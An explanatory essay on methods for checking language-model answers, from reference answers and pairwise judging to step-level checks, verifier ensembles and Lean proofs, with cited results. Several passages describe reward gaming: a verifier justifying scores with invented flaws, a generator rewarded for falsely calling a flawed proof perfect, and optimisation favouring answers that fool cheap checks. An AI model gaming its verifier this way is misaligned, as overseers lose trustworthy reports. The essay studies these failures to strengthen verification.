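A person who recalls that Canberra is the capital of Australia can reject Sydney. A reference answer lets a verifier reject a wrong answer without recalling the right one. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reference helps. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance, with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. People graded 1,200 answers by six models. Five of those models then graded the same answers with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with one written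 by a person.

The table shows how well three of the judges agreed with people, measured by Cohen's κ (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

| Judge | Could it answer the question itself? | No reference | Its own answer | A person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
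| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The judges agreed with people far better on questions they could answer themselves than on ones they couldn't, but they did well on both when given a person's answer. They then accepted fewer wrong answers and also rejected fewer right ones, so they had not just become stricter. Over all the questions, Qwen2.5-7B with a person's answer agreed with people more (0.63) than the much larger GPT-4o did without one (0.47).

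The reference has to be right. Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges references to which people had added errors. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average agreement was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a faulty one. The judges accepted few wrong answers but rejected many right ones for contradicting the reference. A developer who measured only false acceptances might have mistaken the faulty references for an improvement.

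Faulty references also occur by accident. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of the mathematics and reasoning references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. However, developers may not need people to write every reference, because GPT-4o's answers, once people had confirmed they were right, worked almost as well as human-written ones (0.61 against 0.69).

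Even with a good reference, a checker can reject a right answer for its wording. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia re-evaluated five automatic measures of factual accuracy on 11 datasets and found them biased against heavily paraphrased text. The judge's instructions also matter. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language-teaching skills, included a comparison of judges on only 48 tasks. Judges given a reference agreed with people at least as well as judges without one, but judges given a reference and asked to write out their reasoning agreed with people less than both.

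### Solving the problem first

When no reference answer is available, the verifier can write its own before it sees the candidate. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, when judges graded answers one at a time, this raised overall agreement with people for four of the five judges, from 0.24 to 0.43 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.47 to 0.52 for GPT-4o. The benefit did not depend consistently on whether the judge could answer the question. When the judges instead had to pick the better of two answers, writing their own answer first raised agreement for all five on questions they could answer, but for none on questions they could not. GPT-4o's agreement on the questions it could not answer fell from 0.30 to 0.16.

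The likely effect on both error rates follows from a simple model. Suppose the verifier solves a problem correctly with probability q, and accepts only candidates that match its own answer. Let m be the chance that the verifier and the generator give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If the verifier is as likely to solve the problem whether or not the generator did, then:

hit rate = q

false acceptance rate = (1 − q) × m

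A verifier that solves each problem before judging the answer, and solves 70% of them correctly, accepts 70% of right answers. If its wrong answers rarely match the one it is checking (m = 0.1), it accepts only 3% of wrong answers. If most models make the same tempting mistake (m = 0.8), it accepts 24%. Solving first therefore works best against errors that the verifier would not make itself, but the verifier rejects right answers whenever it can't solve the problem.

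The order probably matters as well. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a human parallel.

 

The article cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues, in which people who saw a system's assessment before forming their own usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. Telling a verifier to solve the problem first may not be enough if the candidate answer is already in its context. Even with that instruction, Zhou and colleagues' verifiers still accepted more of the strong generators' errors.

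### Checking a candidate before solving

Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, recommend the opposite order. They show the model an answer and ask it to check that answer before solving the problem. The answer can be arbitrary. For mathematics problems, they always suggested "1" and added that it might be wrong.

One example is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents. If the model first checks whether the ball could cost $1, it works out that the bat would then cost $2 and the total would be $3. It has now written down both conditions, which makes it more likely to find the right answer, 5 cents.

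With this prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 84% to 89% on grade-school problems, from 46% to 53% on MATH-500 and from 27% to 30% on the science questions in GPQA. Across the models tested, answers became about 20% to 50% longer. Gemini 3 Pro reached 94.9% on GPQA, making about 30% fewer errors than without the prompt.

Wu and Yao found little sign that suggesting a wrong answer anchored the models and pulled them towards it. Suggesting "2025" instead of "1" made little difference, as did suggesting a wrong option on GPQA instead of a random one. Suggesting the true answer helped a great deal, which could mean that the models verified it or that they tended to go along with it.

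These are mild tests of anchoring, because "1" is a weak lure for most problems and the prompt warned that it might be wrong. A model's own earlier answer is a stronger lure. Llama-3.1-8B solved 81% of the programming problems in HumanEval on its first attempt, and 90% after checking its first program and solving the problem again. It solved 86% when it also saw its earlier reasoning and tried to refine it. The earlier reasoning may therefore be a stronger anchor than the answer, although the two prompts also gave different instructions.

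Checking first sometimes made models, especially smaller ones, fail problems they would otherwise have solved. Wu and Yao scored the final answers, not the verdicts on the suggested ones, so their results show that checking can improve solving but give neither a hit rate nor a false acceptance rate for verification.

### Comparing two answers

A judge can also pick the better of two answers instead of accepting or rejecting one. Krumdick and colleagues tested GPT-4o without a reference on questions it could answer, and its κ was 0.78 when it compared pairs of answers and 0.46 when it judged answers singly.

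Some of this advantage arises because a pair gives the judge two pieces of evidence for each decision, even though the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the signal detection model, a judge facing equal numbers of right and wrong answers can get at most Φ(d′/2) of its yes/no verdicts right, but it chooses correctly between a right and a wrong answer with probability Φ(d′/√2). With a d′ of 1.4, these are 76% and 84%, which correspond to κ values of about 0.52 and 0.68. Krumdick and colleagues also warn that the difference doesn't prove pairs are better, because every pair had one right and one wrong answer, written by different models, and the answers in some pairs were easy to tell apart.

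A judge's leniency does no harm when it compares two answers, because it doesn't need a threshold for accepting either one. But without a threshold, it can't reject both. If a generator has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, two independent answers will both be wrong 49% of the time, and the judge will still have to pick one. Comparisons are therefore better for ranking answers than for deciding whether an answer is good enough to use.

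### Checking every step

Asking for a verdict on every step can help, but mainly by stopping false rejections. Pandit and colleagues asked verifiers for the first wrong step in a proof in two ways. One prompt asked for its number directly. The other asked for a yes or no on every step, and the researchers took the first "no". They report summary scores, from which one can work out the underlying rates:

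| Verifier | Right solutions accepted | First errors correctly located |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 86% | 63% → 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% → 81% | 53% → 51% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 52% → 90% | 40% → 42% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 88% → 98% | 30% → 20% |

Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a verifier inspect each one more closely and so find errors better. GPT-5's results fit this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-20B located about as many errors as before, but stopped reporting errors in many solutions that had none. Seed-OSS-36B became more lenient. Only 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely right, so the figures in the first column are less certain than those in the second.

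Verdicts on steps also have to be combined into a verdict on the whole solution. If one rejected step is enough to reject the solution, the verifier doesn't need to catch every error. GPT-5 accepted 21% of wrong steps but only 6% of solutions with an error. But one mistaken rejection also rejects a right solution, so GPT-5 accepted 94% of right steps but 86% of right solutions. The rule also does not make up for a verifier that rarely rejects steps. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 41% of the faulty solutions and 98% of the right ones.

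A rubric divides the judgement by requirement instead of by step, and judges using rubrics often accept answers that only partly meet the requirements. A judge given the human raters' rubric may still apply it differently. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, using a GPT-5.4 judge with the raters' 0-to-2 scale and three graded examples. The judge's scores for correctness averaged 1.44, compared with the raters' 1.24, and the two agreed only slightly (κ = 0.14). The judge came closer to the raters on whether the source text, which was in its prompt, supported the answers (1.67 against 1.63, κ = 0.40). These averages don't show whether the judge gave the extra credit to right answers or wrong ones.

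### Training on the generator's newest mistakes

A verifier trained on old mistakes may miss the subtler ones of a better generator. Shao and colleagues therefore retrained their proof verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2 as the generator improved. They began with proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier read each proof, listed the flaws it found and predicted the score, and its reward was:

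reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and justifying it with a flaw that isn't there. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the flaws the verifier reports are real and justify its score. They trained the meta-verifier on experts' ratings of the verifier's criticisms, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but at this stage the predicted scores were no more accurate than before.

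The meta-verifier mattered more for labelling new proofs, which would otherwise have taken experts more and more time. The procedure was:

1. The verifier analyses a new proof several times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier assesses several times whether the flaw is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw holds up, it gets a 1. Otherwise, the researchers discard it or send it to an expert.

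Suppose one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw. The chance that 16 independent analyses all miss it is less than 3%. But if each analysis also has a 5% chance of reporting a flaw in a correct proof, there is a 56% chance that at least one of the 16 will do so. Repeating the analysis therefore catches more wrong proofs but also produces more false reports, and the meta-verifier keeps those reports from causing correct proofs to be rejected.

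This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' in quality checks. But it can't correct for a kind of flaw that the verifier never detects. Every analysis will miss the flaw, the proof will be labelled 1, and the next verifier will learn to accept more proofs like it.

The generator also learned to judge its own proofs. Before this training, it tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its new reward, for properly formatted answers, was:

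reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high if the generator predicts the verifier's score and gives sound reasons. A generator that writes a worthless proof can get a reward of 0.24 by admitting this, but gets nothing if it calls the proof perfect. If the verifier misses the flaw, the incentive reverses, and the generator gets up to 1 for calling the proof perfect but only 0.76 for calling it worthless.

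For the hardest problems, the system kept 64 candidate proofs and refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed 64 separate analyses. Experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 analyses. For the other problems, the generator usually identified real flaws.

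These results suggest the final verdicts were mostly right. But Shao and colleagues report neither hit rates nor false acceptance rates, and they don't compare the system with one whose verifier never trained on the newer proofs. We therefore can't tell how much the hard wrong answers contributed. Other studies give mixed evidence. In Kirchner and colleagues' prover–verifier games, retraining did not make a verifier harder to fool when it was as large as the prover. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, extra training made a verifier better on ordinary answers but easier to exploit.

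### Combining different verifiers

Several weak verifiers can do better than one if they make different mistakes and the more accurate ones get more weight. Suppose one verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and two others each accept 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts 79% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, which is worse on both counts than the best verifier alone.

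Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen (2025), in *Weaver*, weight and combine reward models and prompted judges without labelled answers. They report accuracy comparable to OpenAI's o3-mini on MATH-500, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, 2025) compares the gain to the difference between GPT-4o and o3-mini (69.0% and 86.7%). A single 400-million-parameter model trained to reproduce the combined scores kept up to 98.7% of the performance. These figures measure how often the selected answer is right, not how many right and wrong answers the system would accept. In Iyengar's tests, Weaver did better than single judges on MATH-500 but slightly worse on GPQA.

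It may seem odd that one can weight verifiers without knowing any right answers, but their agreement contains information about their accuracy. Take three verifiers that are each equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Let a be twice a verifier's accuracy minus 1, and e twice the rate at which two verifiers agree, minus 1. If their mistakes are independent, then:

a₁ = √(e₁₂ × e₁₃ / e₂₃)

For example, suppose the first verifier is 90% accurate and the others are 70% accurate. The first agrees with each of the others 66% of the time, and the others agree with each other 58% of the time. From these agreement rates, the formula correctly gives the first verifier's accuracy as 90%.

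Suppose the two weaker verifiers share two-thirds of their mistakes, so that they agree 80% of the time. The same formula then estimates their accuracy at about 89% and the best verifier's at 71%, because without labels it can't distinguish agreement on a lure from agreement on a right answer. Shared errors therefore limit the gain both because the other verifiers can't correct them and because the verifiers that make them can get more weight.

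Asking the same model several times adds even less variety. In *SECQUE* (2025), a test of financial analysis, five runs of one judge gave the same score 85.5% of the time, so pooling the runs could change the verdict only in the remaining cases. Pooling improved agreement with people by up to 4%. Judges from different model families are better, though their errors overlap too.

### Running the code or checking the proof

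A program that runs a test, or a proof checker that examines every inference, doesn't depend on whether an answer looks right. A person who is unsure whether "sleep" was on the list can similarly check a written copy.

Tests such as HumanEval's accept a wrong program if they never trigger its bug. Adding tests can only lower the false acceptance rate. Unlike making a judge stricter, it doesn't cause correct programs to be rejected, as long as every test is correct. A faulty test, like a faulty reference, can reject correct programs.

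Shao and colleagues point out that once a formal proof compiles in a proof assistant such as Lean, it is guaranteed to be correct. Apart from bugs in the checker, the false acceptance rate for the formal statement is zero. The hit rate is lower, because Lean can't accept a right argument until it has been written out in full in a formal language. Formal proofs are getting easier to produce. Seed-Prover, a system that writes them, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad.

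A Lean proof guarantees only the statement that someone wrote in Lean, which may not be the claim they meant. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. For example, a theorem about triangles might accidentally assume sides of 1, 2 and 5, which no triangle can have. Someone still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the intended claim, and a statement that lacks one condition is a good lure for that person.

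Strong checks of this kind often take too many resources to run on every answer. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* shows that the best policy uses two thresholds. It accepts answers that score above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the stronger check. In the worked example from the start, right answers average 1.5 on the judge's scale and lures 1.0. If the thresholds are 0 and 2 and the stronger check makes no mistakes, the combined system accepts 93% of right answers and 16% of lures. The judge alone, with a criterion of 2, would accept the same share of lures but only 31% of right answers.

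Achieving this requires running the stronger check on about two-thirds of the lures and nearly as many of the right answers. The check is never run on the 16% of lures that score above 2, which are the ones that best-of-N selection and training favour. A developer who selects or trains hard against the low-compute score would also need to send some of the highest-scoring answers to the stronger check.
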